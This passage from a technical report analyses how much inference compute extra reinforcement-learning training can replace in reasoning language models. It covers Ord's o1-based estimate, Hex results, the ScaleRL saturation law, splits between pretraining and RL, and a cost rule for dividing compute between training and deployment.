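The rates of 0.4 to 0.7 calculated earlier from the AIME runs of Cheng and colleagues are better independent support, because they come from a Qwen model and share no data with OpenAI's charts. But they measure inference in samples, and on o1, longer reasoning and extra samples had very different slopes, so the close agreement with o1 is partly a coincidence.

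### When rollouts get longer during training

The rate from the o1 charts is hard to interpret if o1's answers grew longer during RL, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so ten times more compute allows only about 3.2 times more steps.

The implication for ρ depends on how OpenAI tested the model during training. If every version reasoned for the same length on AIME, the 16.5-point gain came from only 3.2 times as many training steps. Had the rollouts stayed the same length, ten times the compute would have allowed ten times as many steps. If accuracy is log-linear in steps, that would have added 33 points, giving a ρ of 1.1, close to the rate in Hex.

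Suppose instead that each version reasoned for as long as it had learned to, so that ten times more RL compute also made its answers 3.2 times longer. At 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, the extra length would account for 15 points. The gain from training with answer length held fixed would be only the remaining 1.5 points, and ρ would be 0.05.

OpenAI says it tested o1 at the maximal test-time setting unless otherwise specified, which could mean that the answers were free to grow. But with a ρ of 0.05, ten times more RL would replace only about a tenth of the tokens, whereas it appeared to replace two thirds in the comparison of o1 and o3. Either o1's answers grew more slowly than assumed in this example, or OpenAI held their length roughly constant for the training chart, or most of o3's improvement came from something other than RL compute.

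Ord argues that poor returns fit with how little information a model gets from RL, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what it gets from pretraining per FLOP. But a constant disadvantage can't explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute, its curve would move four orders of magnitude to the right on a logarithmic axis and stay just as steep. Longer rollouts may also link this argument to Ord's estimate, since they could make the disadvantage grow.

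The slope becomes shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training. It grows when rollouts get longer but each still receives a single reward for a right or wrong answer, because the same small amount of information then takes more tokens to obtain. A developer could avoid this by limiting rollout length, but the model might then not learn to use long reasoning.

### Epoch AI's reply and later evidence

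In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the data behind Ord's estimate are limited. The compute axes have no numbers, there are few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The version of the charts with relative numbers partly addresses the first criticism by confirming the hundredfold range on both axes, but the other two criticisms still apply.

More importantly, Epoch AI argues that the RL slope has probably improved since o1 and o3. RL was then a small part of total training compute, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. To show how much the method matters, Epoch AI cites a recipe from Khatri and colleagues that had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 used. Better and more varied training tasks may also have helped.

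If better methods doubled a from 16.5 to 33 points and b stayed at 30, ρ would rise to 1.1. But better RL could also make longer reasoning more useful, which would raise b and cancel part of the increase in ρ. Epoch AI agrees with Ord on the direction of the trade, saying that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve with more inference compute.

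In February 2026, Ord suggested dividing compute between pretraining, RL and inference according to how much each improves capabilities per doubling, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2 (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord, 2026). This implies a ρ of 0.5 for RL and 1.5 for pretraining. Both match the figures in his essay, so the ratio is not a new measurement.

The inference slope may also change for chains of thought longer than these charts cover. If a chain of thought outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol), the model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning. In a later comment, Ord guesses that the inference slope would then fall slightly. If the gain from training stayed the same, ρ would rise.

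### The estimate for a GPT-level jump

Ord also uses his rate to estimate how much more RL compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Citing Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, he takes 100 times more training to be worth about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, he concludes that the improvement would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

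The figure of 1,000 doesn't match Jones's result for Hex, where 100 times more training replaces only about 225 times more search. With Ord's ρ of 0.5 for RL, the required increase in RL compute is 225 squared, or about 50,000 times, which is a twentieth of his estimate of 1,000,000.

Villalobos and Atkinson give several rates, and these lead to very different answers. The last column of the table squares the middle one.

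| Rate between training and inference | Inference worth 100 times more training | RL needed for a GPT-level jump |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex at high performance (0.7) | about 25 times | about 630 times |
| Jones, Hex (1.18) | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode with ten submissions (1.45) | about 800 times | about 630,000 times |
| Ord (1.5) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
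| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode with easy checking (2) | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

Ord's figure is a reasonable round number if AlphaCode with ten submissions is the right guide. But Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this trade could save at most one order of magnitude of training compute, and a jump of one GPT level requires two. The range in the table is too wide to support any particular number.

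Combining the two rates at all is also a problem, because the training in Hex was RL. Ord uses Jones's result as evidence about pretraining, then applies a second, much lower rate for RL on language models.

The two rates also come from different kinds of inference, the first from tree search and repeated sampling and the second from longer reasoning. On AIME, ranking 1,000 samples instead of drawing one added 19 points to o1's score. If RL continued to add 16.5 points per order of magnitude at that level, about 14 times more RL compute would have produced the same gain. By Ord's method, matching 1,000 times more inference would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

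Ord's conclusion that such a jump is impractical is more robust than the number. His example is Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 processors. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each processor with five data centres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity production. By the same arithmetic, an increase of 50,000 times would still take 50,000 such data centres and about three months of the world's electricity. An increase of 630 times would be far more manageable, but only the lowest rate in the table gives that figure.

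### Why Hex and o1 give different rates

The difference between 1.18 and 0.5 may be smaller than it looks. Villalobos and Atkinson found a rate of only about 0.7 among strong Hex players, and the o1 rate could be as high as 0.72, allowing for errors in reading the charts. If the difference is real, it could have several causes, some better supported than others.

Measuring Hex in Elo and o1 in accuracy can't be the main reason their exchange rates differ. At a given level of performance, changing the scale multiplies the slopes a and b by the same factor, so their ratio ρ stays the same. Ord's two slopes cover different ranges of accuracy, so the choice of scale could still have a small effect. Converting accuracy to log odds, the scale behind Elo, gives about 120 Elo points per order of magnitude of RL compute and 240 per order of magnitude of inference compute. This lowers ρ for o1 from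 0.55 to 0.49, which is slightly further from the Hex value.

Network size is a more plausible cause. Each of Jones's networks improved for a while and then levelled off, and his rate comes from the best agents across many sizes. A developer who keeps training one network can't switch to a larger one when gains slow. If o1's curve comes from a single network, its slope should be lower for this reason.

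Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached higher performance under RL, which fits this explanation but doesn't show how much network size changes ρ. One could test the explanation in Hex by drawing separate equal-performance curves for each network size. Jones published his code, models and data, so this wouldn't require training new agents.

Another difference is that Hex agents begin with random play, while o1 began as a pretrained language model, so it may already have made the easiest gains. Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining increases the gain from RL, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they didn't measure how pretraining changes the gain from inference. If pretraining raises b more than a, a pretrained model could still have a lower ρ.

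The training signal may also matter. AlphaZero's network learns from the search's own move probabilities at every position, while a language model trained with a single reward for the final answer gets much less guidance. It learns which attempts succeeded, but not what a longer chain of thought would have concluded at each point. This difference would explain why training replaces search so well in Hex.

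The Hex results of Anthony and colleagues show how effective this kind of learning can be, but they don't test whether the explanation holds for language models. A proper test would be to train a language model to give the conclusions of its own longer reasoning after a shorter chain of thought, then compare the resulting exchange rate with the one from ordinary RL at the same training compute.

Growing rollouts could explain the gap without these other differences. A 9×9 Hex game has at most 81 moves, and Jones used a 64-node search for each move throughout training, so for a network of a given size, the compute per game can't keep growing as it can for a chain of thought. If o1's rollouts grew in proportion to training steps, and its tests used a fixed reasoning length, correcting for that growth raises ρ from 0.55 to 1.1.

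This correction relies on two assumptions about o1 that the charts can't confirm. Researchers could test it directly on an open model by running RL once with a fixed limit on rollout length and once with a limit that rises during training, then evaluating every checkpoint at the same set of reasoning lengths. If the fixed-limit run had about twice the slope of the other run per unit of training compute, and the inference slope stayed the same, longer rollouts would explain most of the difference from Hex.

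## How the returns to RL compute level off

Ord's rate for o1 is based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. That can be true for only part of a training run, because RL curves eventually flatten. Further training then replaces less inference compute, so the exchange rate depends on how far along its curve a model already is.

### The ScaleRL law

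Khatri and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this flattening. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on RL for mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set, and every 100 steps they measured the model's pass rate on them, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. They then fitted an S-curve relating the pass rate R to RL compute C:

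$$R - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, since the denominator is 2 when C equals C_mid. B controls how steeply R rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but only about 10 times as much if B is 1.9.

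ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend, has a ceiling of 0.61 in its standard form, with B at 1.92 and C_mid at about 2,500 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model makes 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and, in less stable setups, often departs from the later trend.

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The power law and the S-curve are nearly the same at high compute, but they predict very different ceilings when fitted to earlier data. For the longest run, a power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours puts the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowers that estimate to 0.74. The S-curve gives 0.645 with either starting point, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

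The law describes only runs that remain stable. When 10–15% of rollouts hit the length limit before finishing, training typically became unstable and performance fell without recovering. This happened to a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices one at a time on a basic recipe. Two of these choices raised the ceiling substantially.

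One was numerical precision. The processors that generate rollouts and those that update the model run different code, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which rounding errors distort. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

The other choice that moved the ceiling was the loss function. The common DAPO loss ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update, and even changing this cut-off moved the ceiling. An alternative called CISPO keeps every token in the update but caps its weight.

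Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens, how it normalises rewards, and whether it penalises long answers. Sending updated parameters to the generators while they are still producing answers also cut a lot of idle time. Khatri and colleagues mostly treat that as a gain in efficiency, though in one place they also credit it with raising the ceiling.

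The same choice can raise the ceiling in one recipe and affect only efficiency in another, presumably because several of the fixes address the same instabilities. Removing one component at a time from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, left nearly all the ceilings within the error margin of 0.02. Going back to DAPO lowered the efficiency exponent B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling A. The precision fix, which added 9 points in the basic recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full one, though it still helped a larger model.

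Changes to the scale of the run had clearer effects on the ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Generation limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both took more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway point, so a developer with little training compute would do better without them. Longer rollouts and Scout raise the ceiling, but they can also increase inference compute. A longer limit lets the model write more, and Scout uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, roughly twice as many as the smaller model. Only the larger batch raises the ceiling without directly increasing the compute per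 answer.

Dividing a fixed RL compute budget differently can also make training more efficient. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that runs with few rollouts per problem improve quickly but plateau early, so the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget until it levels off.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divided a fixed compute budget between generating rollouts, updating the model and computing rewards. When simple rules scored the answers, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their compute for updates. With a process reward model, a second network that scores the steps of the reasoning, that share was about 44%, partly because the second network used some of the budget.

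These percentages are a weak guide for other projects. Wilhelm and Kao used small models, two rollouts per problem and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. When they measured accuracy on 500 test questions instead of training reward, runs that used a lot of compute on updates often scored highest, even with the process reward model. The best runs for the five reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a range too narrow to rank the systems with so few questions.

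### How well early training predicts the rest

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. The later measurements followed the extrapolated curve closely. The same was true when they fitted the law to the first 16,000 of Scout's 45,000 GPU-hours and to the first half of each 16,000-hour run.

This test is less demanding than the amounts of compute suggest. According to the fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the training therefore added at most 3 percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate was, and a prediction of no further improvement would have been nearly right. In the Scout run and the standard 16,000-hour run, the model had also made about 90% of its gain before the extrapolation began.

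The tests establish that once the curve has started to bend, it levels off where the fit predicts. Predicting the ceiling from data that end near C_mid would be harder, and more useful to a developer choosing between recipes.

The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. A developer who relies on the validation curve could therefore miss the point where further RL stops saving inference compute on users' problems.

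### The exchange rate along the curve

Let s be the share of the total gain that the model has made so far, so that s is 0.5 at C_mid and close to 1 near the ceiling. Differentiating the law with respect to the logarithm of compute gives the slope of the training curve. Multiplying by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, expresses it per order of magnitude:

$$a = 2.303\,B\,(A - R_0)\,s(1-s), \qquad \rho = \frac{a}{b}$$

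Here b is still the gain from ten times more inference compute. The product s(1 − s) is largest at the midpoint and falls towards zero at both ends, so ρ does the same if b stays constant.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with B equal to 1. Suppose also that ten times more inference adds 30 points, as in Ord's reading of o1.

| Share of gain made (s) | RL compute | Pass rate | Slope a, in points | ρ |
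|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 × C_mid | 24% | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | C_mid | 40% | 23.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 3 × C_mid | 50% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 9 × C_mid | 56% | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 99 × C_mid | 59.6% | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Each rate applies only at its own point on the curve. If the developer multiplies RL compute by ten starting from C_mid, the pass rate rises by about 16 points rather than the 23 implied by the slope at C_mid, because the slope falls as compute increases. The average rate over that step is 0.55, but the rate at the end is only 0.25. A single figure measured over a wide range, like Ord's for o1, can therefore be well above the rate at the end of that range.

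The law also limits how much inference compute further RL can replace. At s = 0.9, the model is 4 points below its ceiling. At 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute, gaining those 4 points takes 1.36 times as much inference compute, so even unlimited RL with this recipe would cut the inference compute needed by only about a quarter. From the midpoint, unlimited RL could cut it by at most a factor of 4.6.

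A recipe that levels off at 60% leaves 40% of the problems unsolved, and longer reasoning or more samples may still solve some of them. In that case ρ falls to zero. When scores near a benchmark's maximum, by contrast, training and inference both stop adding points. Khatri and colleagues didn't measure an inference slope, so b staying at 30 points near their ceilings is an assumption.

A better recipe can save inference compute without more RL. Suppose an improvement raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, as the precision fix did, and leaves B and C_mid unchanged. A model that started at 0.2 and has made 90% of its possible gain would score about 8 points higher after the same amount of training. If each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 points, the model could match its old score with a little over half the inference compute. The slope of the RL curve would also be 28% steeper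 at every stage, which would raise ρ by 28%.

A larger B raises the rate near the midpoint but makes it fall sooner. If B were 1.92 and the rest of the example stayed the same, ρ would peak at about 1.5, but the model would go from 10% to 90% of its gain within a tenfold increase in compute.

B can also differ between subjects within one run. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain would take about 9 times more compute in mathematics and 56 times more in programming. More RL could therefore reach a point where it saves almost no inference compute on mathematics but still saves some on programming.

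### Straight line or S-curve

Many RL runs end before their curves visibly flatten, and researchers often fit a straight line to them instead of an S-curve. Shen and colleagues explain that the S-curve is approximately log-linear over a short stretch away from saturation. The log-linear gains that Meta and Microsoft AI report are therefore compatible with an eventual ceiling.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the two forms by fitting both to the 200-step Qwen runs, then continuing the training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run that also included programming problems levelled off, and there the S-curve was more accurate on AIME, on MATH500 and on average. The straight line increasingly overestimated that run's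 scores.

The choice of curve affects the exchange rate even where both curves fit well. On AIME 2024, the straight line for the mathematics run has a slope of 13 points per order of magnitude, which gave the ρ of about 0.4 calculated earlier for extra samples. The S-curve for the same run has a ceiling of 36.1%, and the model had already reached 33.1% at step 200. The S-curve's slope at that step is about 7 points per order of magnitude, which would make ρ about 0.2. Since the run later followed the straight line more closely, 0.4 is probably the better estimate, at least up to twice the compute.

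The earlier figure of 0.7 for the run with programming needs more caution. That model scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 at step 200, against a fitted ceiling of 46.6%. The 0.7 rate describes the whole fitted range, and the true rate was probably much lower by the end of it.

Fitted ceilings are often unreliable when a run ends early. For the mathematics run on MATH500, the best fit put the ceiling, A, at 100%, the highest value allowed, and C_mid close to the end of the data. For the other run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling was 48.5% when the fit used GPU-hours and 38.0% when it used training steps, although both fits used the same scores. The model had already scored 36.7%, so a developer deciding whether more RL could replace inference on that benchmark would reach opposite conclusions from the two fits.

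Outside mathematics, scores fluctuated too much during training for either curve to predict them reliably. The average over five benchmarks was smoother, but a good forecast of the average doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any one benchmark. This was also a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues set, since their validation problems matched the training problems.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

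When RL approaches its ceiling, a developer can put additional compute into pretraining a better base model. Shen and colleagues studied this division with small language models that play chess. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces and then applied RL on chess puzzles, using 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The results fit a joint law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, D)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

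L is the model's prediction error on held-out games after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the puzzle score at C_ref, and it rises as the prediction error falls. The function g is the slope of the RL curve, and it increases mainly with the number of pretraining tokens and less with model size. Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes further RL more productive.

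Shen and colleagues used the law to simulate training runs, trying 400 ways of splitting each total budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, where the larger models had larger budgets. In actual runs with a 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At low budgets the base model was too weak for RL to achieve much, but as the budget grew, more pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of additional compute.

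Suppose ten times more pretraining compute always adds p points and ten times more RL compute always adds a points. The score is highest when RL receives a share a/(a + p) of the total compute. An RL share of 20% then means that pretraining adds four times as many points per tenfold increase as RL, and a share of 28% means about 2.6 times as many. Ord's suggested ratio of 3:1 corresponds to 25%, between the two, but the agreement may be accidental because his ratio comes from very different systems.

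The simulated RL shares are probably too high for larger budgets, because the joint law is log-linear in RL compute with no ceiling and so likely overestimates what RL can add in long runs. The shares also apply to a single attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, more pretraining often improved the results more than the same compute spent on RL, so a developer whose users will draw many samples should give RL a smaller share.

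Pretraining also affects the ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models had RL runs long enough for Shen and colleagues to fit the full S-curve, and for those models the ceiling could be predicted from the pretraining error. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, longer pretraining again led to higher scores and steeper RL curves, but the test did not cover how best to divide compute.

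Some of the budget can also go to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL that continues ordinary next-token training on problems like those used in RL. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL scored 10.8% higher than RL alone on the hardest problems.

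RL by itself extended what these models could solve within 128 attempts only when it used problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. It also did not carry skills over to a kind of story problem absent from the pretraining data, but it did when such problems made up just 1% of that data. A flat RL curve may therefore mean that the model lacks something a small amount of other training could supply.

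None of these studies measured frontier models. The largest chess model that Shen and colleagues trained to estimate the best RL share had 680 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would take half an hour on the 200,000 processors xAI used for Grok 4. The ceilings and best shares for frontier models could be quite different, and estimating them would require training curves that the developers keep private.

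## Dividing a budget between training and deployment

A developer has to divide its compute between training a model and running it for users. Training uses compute once, while inference uses it on every query, so the best division depends on the expected number of queries as well as on the exchange rate.

### The cost rule

Suppose a model has to reach a fixed score and will answer Q queries over its lifetime. With T as the RL compute and I as the inference compute per query, the developer wants the smallest total T + Q·I. Pretraining stays out of the sum because it is the same whatever the choice of T. Along an equal-performance curve with a constant exchange rate, I equals K·T^(−ρ) for some constant K. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

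$$\frac{d}{dT}\left(T + QKT^{-\rho}\right) = 1 - \frac{\rho\,QI}{T} = 0, \qquad T = \rho\,QI$$

Total compute is smallest when RL compute, T, equals ρ times lifetime inference compute, QI. Increasing RL compute by 1% adds 0.01T and cuts inference compute by about ρ per cent, which saves about 0.01ρQI. More RL lowers the total as long as the saving is larger than the addition. At the best split, RL takes a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the total, which is a third at Ord's o1 rate of 0.5 and 54% at Jones's Hex rate of 1.18. The same split gives the highest score for a fixed budget.

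To find the best split from an existing plan with RL compute T₀ and inference compute I₀ per query, multiply the RL compute by

$$x = \left(\frac{\rho\,QI_0}{T_0}\right)^{1/(1+\rho)}$$

and divide the inference compute per query by x^ρ. The exponent is below 1, so RL compute should grow more slowly than the number of queries. Ten times as many queries justify about 4.6 times as much RL at a ρ of 0.5, and 2.9 times as much at 1.18.

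### A plan with too little training

A developer might plan to use 10²³ FLOP on RL and expect to use 10²⁵ FLOP on inference over the model's lifetime. That is enough inference compute for 50 billion queries at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, the figure from the earlier 10-billion-parameter example. Inference would take 100 times as much compute as RL, far more than either exchange rate implies it should.

| | RL compute (FLOP) | Lifetime inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Saving |
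|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | |
| Best split at ρ = 0.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 60% |
| Best split at ρ = 1.18 | 8.9 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 84% |

In this example, the optimal amount of RL is smaller at the higher exchange rate, although it is a larger share of the total. Each tenfold increase in training reduces the inference needed by so much that the developer reaches the balance point sooner.

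The saving depends heavily on ρ, but the decision about how much to train doesn't. If the developer assumes the Hex rate and trains with 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP when the true rate is 0.5, the total is only 4% above the minimum. The opposite mistake puts it 10% above. A developer this far from the best split should train about ten times longer whichever measurement is right.

For a model with few users, the best plan under this rule can be to train less. If lifetime inference were only 10²¹ FLOP, the best plan at a ρ of 0.5 would use about 1/34 of the original RL compute and 5.8 times as much inference compute per query. That may not work for a reasoning model, because with much less RL it may stop benefiting from longer chains of thought before it reaches the required score.

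The calculation also assumes that ρ stays constant while RL compute rises about tenfold. If returns instead follow the invented S-curve from the previous section (a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a gain of 30 percentage points from ten times more inference), and the original plan ends at the curve's midpoint, the best amount of RL is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the saving is 62%. At that point ρ has fallen to 0.29, which equals the ratio of RL compute to inference compute, so the rule still holds if ρ means the rate at the chosen point.

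The sum also treats all FLOP as equally expensive. If training and inference FLOP have different prices, the rule applies to the money spent on each. The sum also treats the number of queries as known in advance and independent of price, though users who pay less per answer will probably ask more questions.

Pretraining doesn't affect the best split between RL and inference, but it makes the saving a smaller share of total compute. Including 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining reduces the saving from 60% to 30% when ρ is 0.5, and from 84% to 42% when ρ is 1.18.

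### Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal spending

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule for training compute as a whole. If β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, training should receive a fraction α/(α + β) of the total. In this report's notation, α/β is ρ.

In an example from Epoch AI, a laboratory uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. At an exchange rate of 1, ten times as much training compute allows the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. The laboratory can therefore use 10 zettaFLOP on each, which reduces its total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

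The conclusion does not depend on ρ being exactly 1. Training and inference would differ by a factor of ten at the best split only if ρ were 0.1 or 10. Epoch AI finds no support for values that extreme in the trades that Villalobos and Atkinson catalogued, which include tree search, repeated sampling and pruning (removing part of a trained network). Their catalogue has no number for chain of thought, the main use of inference compute in today's reasoning models. Ord's rate of 0.5 helps fill that gap and is well inside Epoch AI's range.

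As a rough check, Epoch AI used a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training a model and running inference for a year therefore took similar amounts of compute, though the estimate ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

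In a related analysis, Epoch AI treats the output of a group of chips as proportional to I·T^c, where I is now total inference compute and c corresponds to ρ. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output, and training the model with more compute makes every copy more productive. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is 2.8 when c is 0.5 and 4.5 when c is 1.18. For a fixed number of chips, output is again highest when training gets a share c/(1 + c) of them.

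This argument only requires that training and inference compute can be traded for each other while their ratio stays between two bounds. Epoch AI expects the trade to stop working eventually even within those bounds, because every output takes some minimum amount of compute.

Epoch AI thinks its prediction of roughly equal spending is most likely to fail if developers exhaust the known ways of saving inference compute. A laboratory could then spend most of its compute on inference because more training no longer helps. The analysis also leaves out the falling price of compute, which favours spending later, and the tighter limits that memory speed can put on inference.

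### Why ten times more RL stopped being cheap

RL started from such a small base that developers could multiply it many times without much effect on their total training costs. Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. Ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
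|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The first row shows why, as Ord argues, the move from o1 to o3 could be a good deal despite poor returns to RL. A company with as many users as OpenAI would have spent far more to get the same improvement by tripling the reasoning tokens on every query.

According to Ord, a chart in the launch video for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining compute. In October 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not reached it. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million.

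Whether more RL is worthwhile depends on how much compute it adds, and the percentage increase in total training compute can be a poor guide to that. At a ρ of 0.5, increasing RL compute tenfold cuts inference compute by 68% but adds nine times the present RL compute. The increase therefore reduces total compute only if lifetime inference would otherwise use at least 13 times the present RL compute.

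Suppose pretraining took 10²⁵ FLOP. If RL used 1% of that, a tenfold increase in RL would save compute overall once lifetime inference exceeded about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a popular model would pass easily. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI predicts that training and inference compute will be roughly equal, which in this second case puts lifetime inference at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the tenfold increase would use far more compute than it saved. By the cost rule, the best amount of RL at that inference volume is 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount already in use.

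Ord's expectation that cheap RL scaling would end at about this point therefore agrees with the cost rule, provided his exchange rate is right. A company can still choose to train further if that lets the model do tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible. The rule also allows RL training to keep growing with the number of queries.

### Smaller models and longer pretraining

Pretraining offers a similar trade, because a smaller model uses less compute per generated token. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average prediction error, from its parameters N and training tokens D. The usual recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but doesn't account for how much people will use the model.

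Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to trade model size for inference compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, a month before OpenAI announced o1. They chose the inference method according to each prompt's difficulty, which made inference more than four times as efficient as best-of-n sampling. With total FLOP held equal, a small model using extra inference compute could outperform a model 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success.

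How much extra inference the small model gets in such a comparison depends on the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. If both models pretrain on D tokens, and the larger one has M times the parameters and later generates G tokens, then for the same total compute the smaller model can generate

$$M + 3(M-1)\frac{D}{G}$$

times as many tokens. With M at 14, this is about 400 times as many when G is a tenth of D, 53 times when they are equal, and 18 times when G is ten times D. In a lightly used model, the compute saved on pretraining pays for a great deal of extra thinking. In a heavily used one, the small model can afford little more than its lower cost per token provides.

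Later experiments found that inference compute could make up for larger differences in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems. The best way to use inference compute depended on the model, the process reward model that scored its steps, and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and likewise found no method that was best in every case. A developer who divides a budget using the exchange rate for a poor inference method will therefore put too much of it into training.

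Sardana, Doubov and Frankle added the compute for serving a model to the Chinchilla calculation in 2023. At the Chinchilla optimum, making the model slightly smaller barely changes the training compute needed to reach the same loss, because that compute is already at its minimum. But it reduces the compute per generated token in proportion to the reduction in size. Any expected use is therefore a reason to train a somewhat smaller model on more data.

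Each further step from the optimum takes a larger increase in training compute for the same proportional saving in inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the trade can save at most 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute (a factor of five) for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute (a factor of 16), an average ρ of about 0.6.

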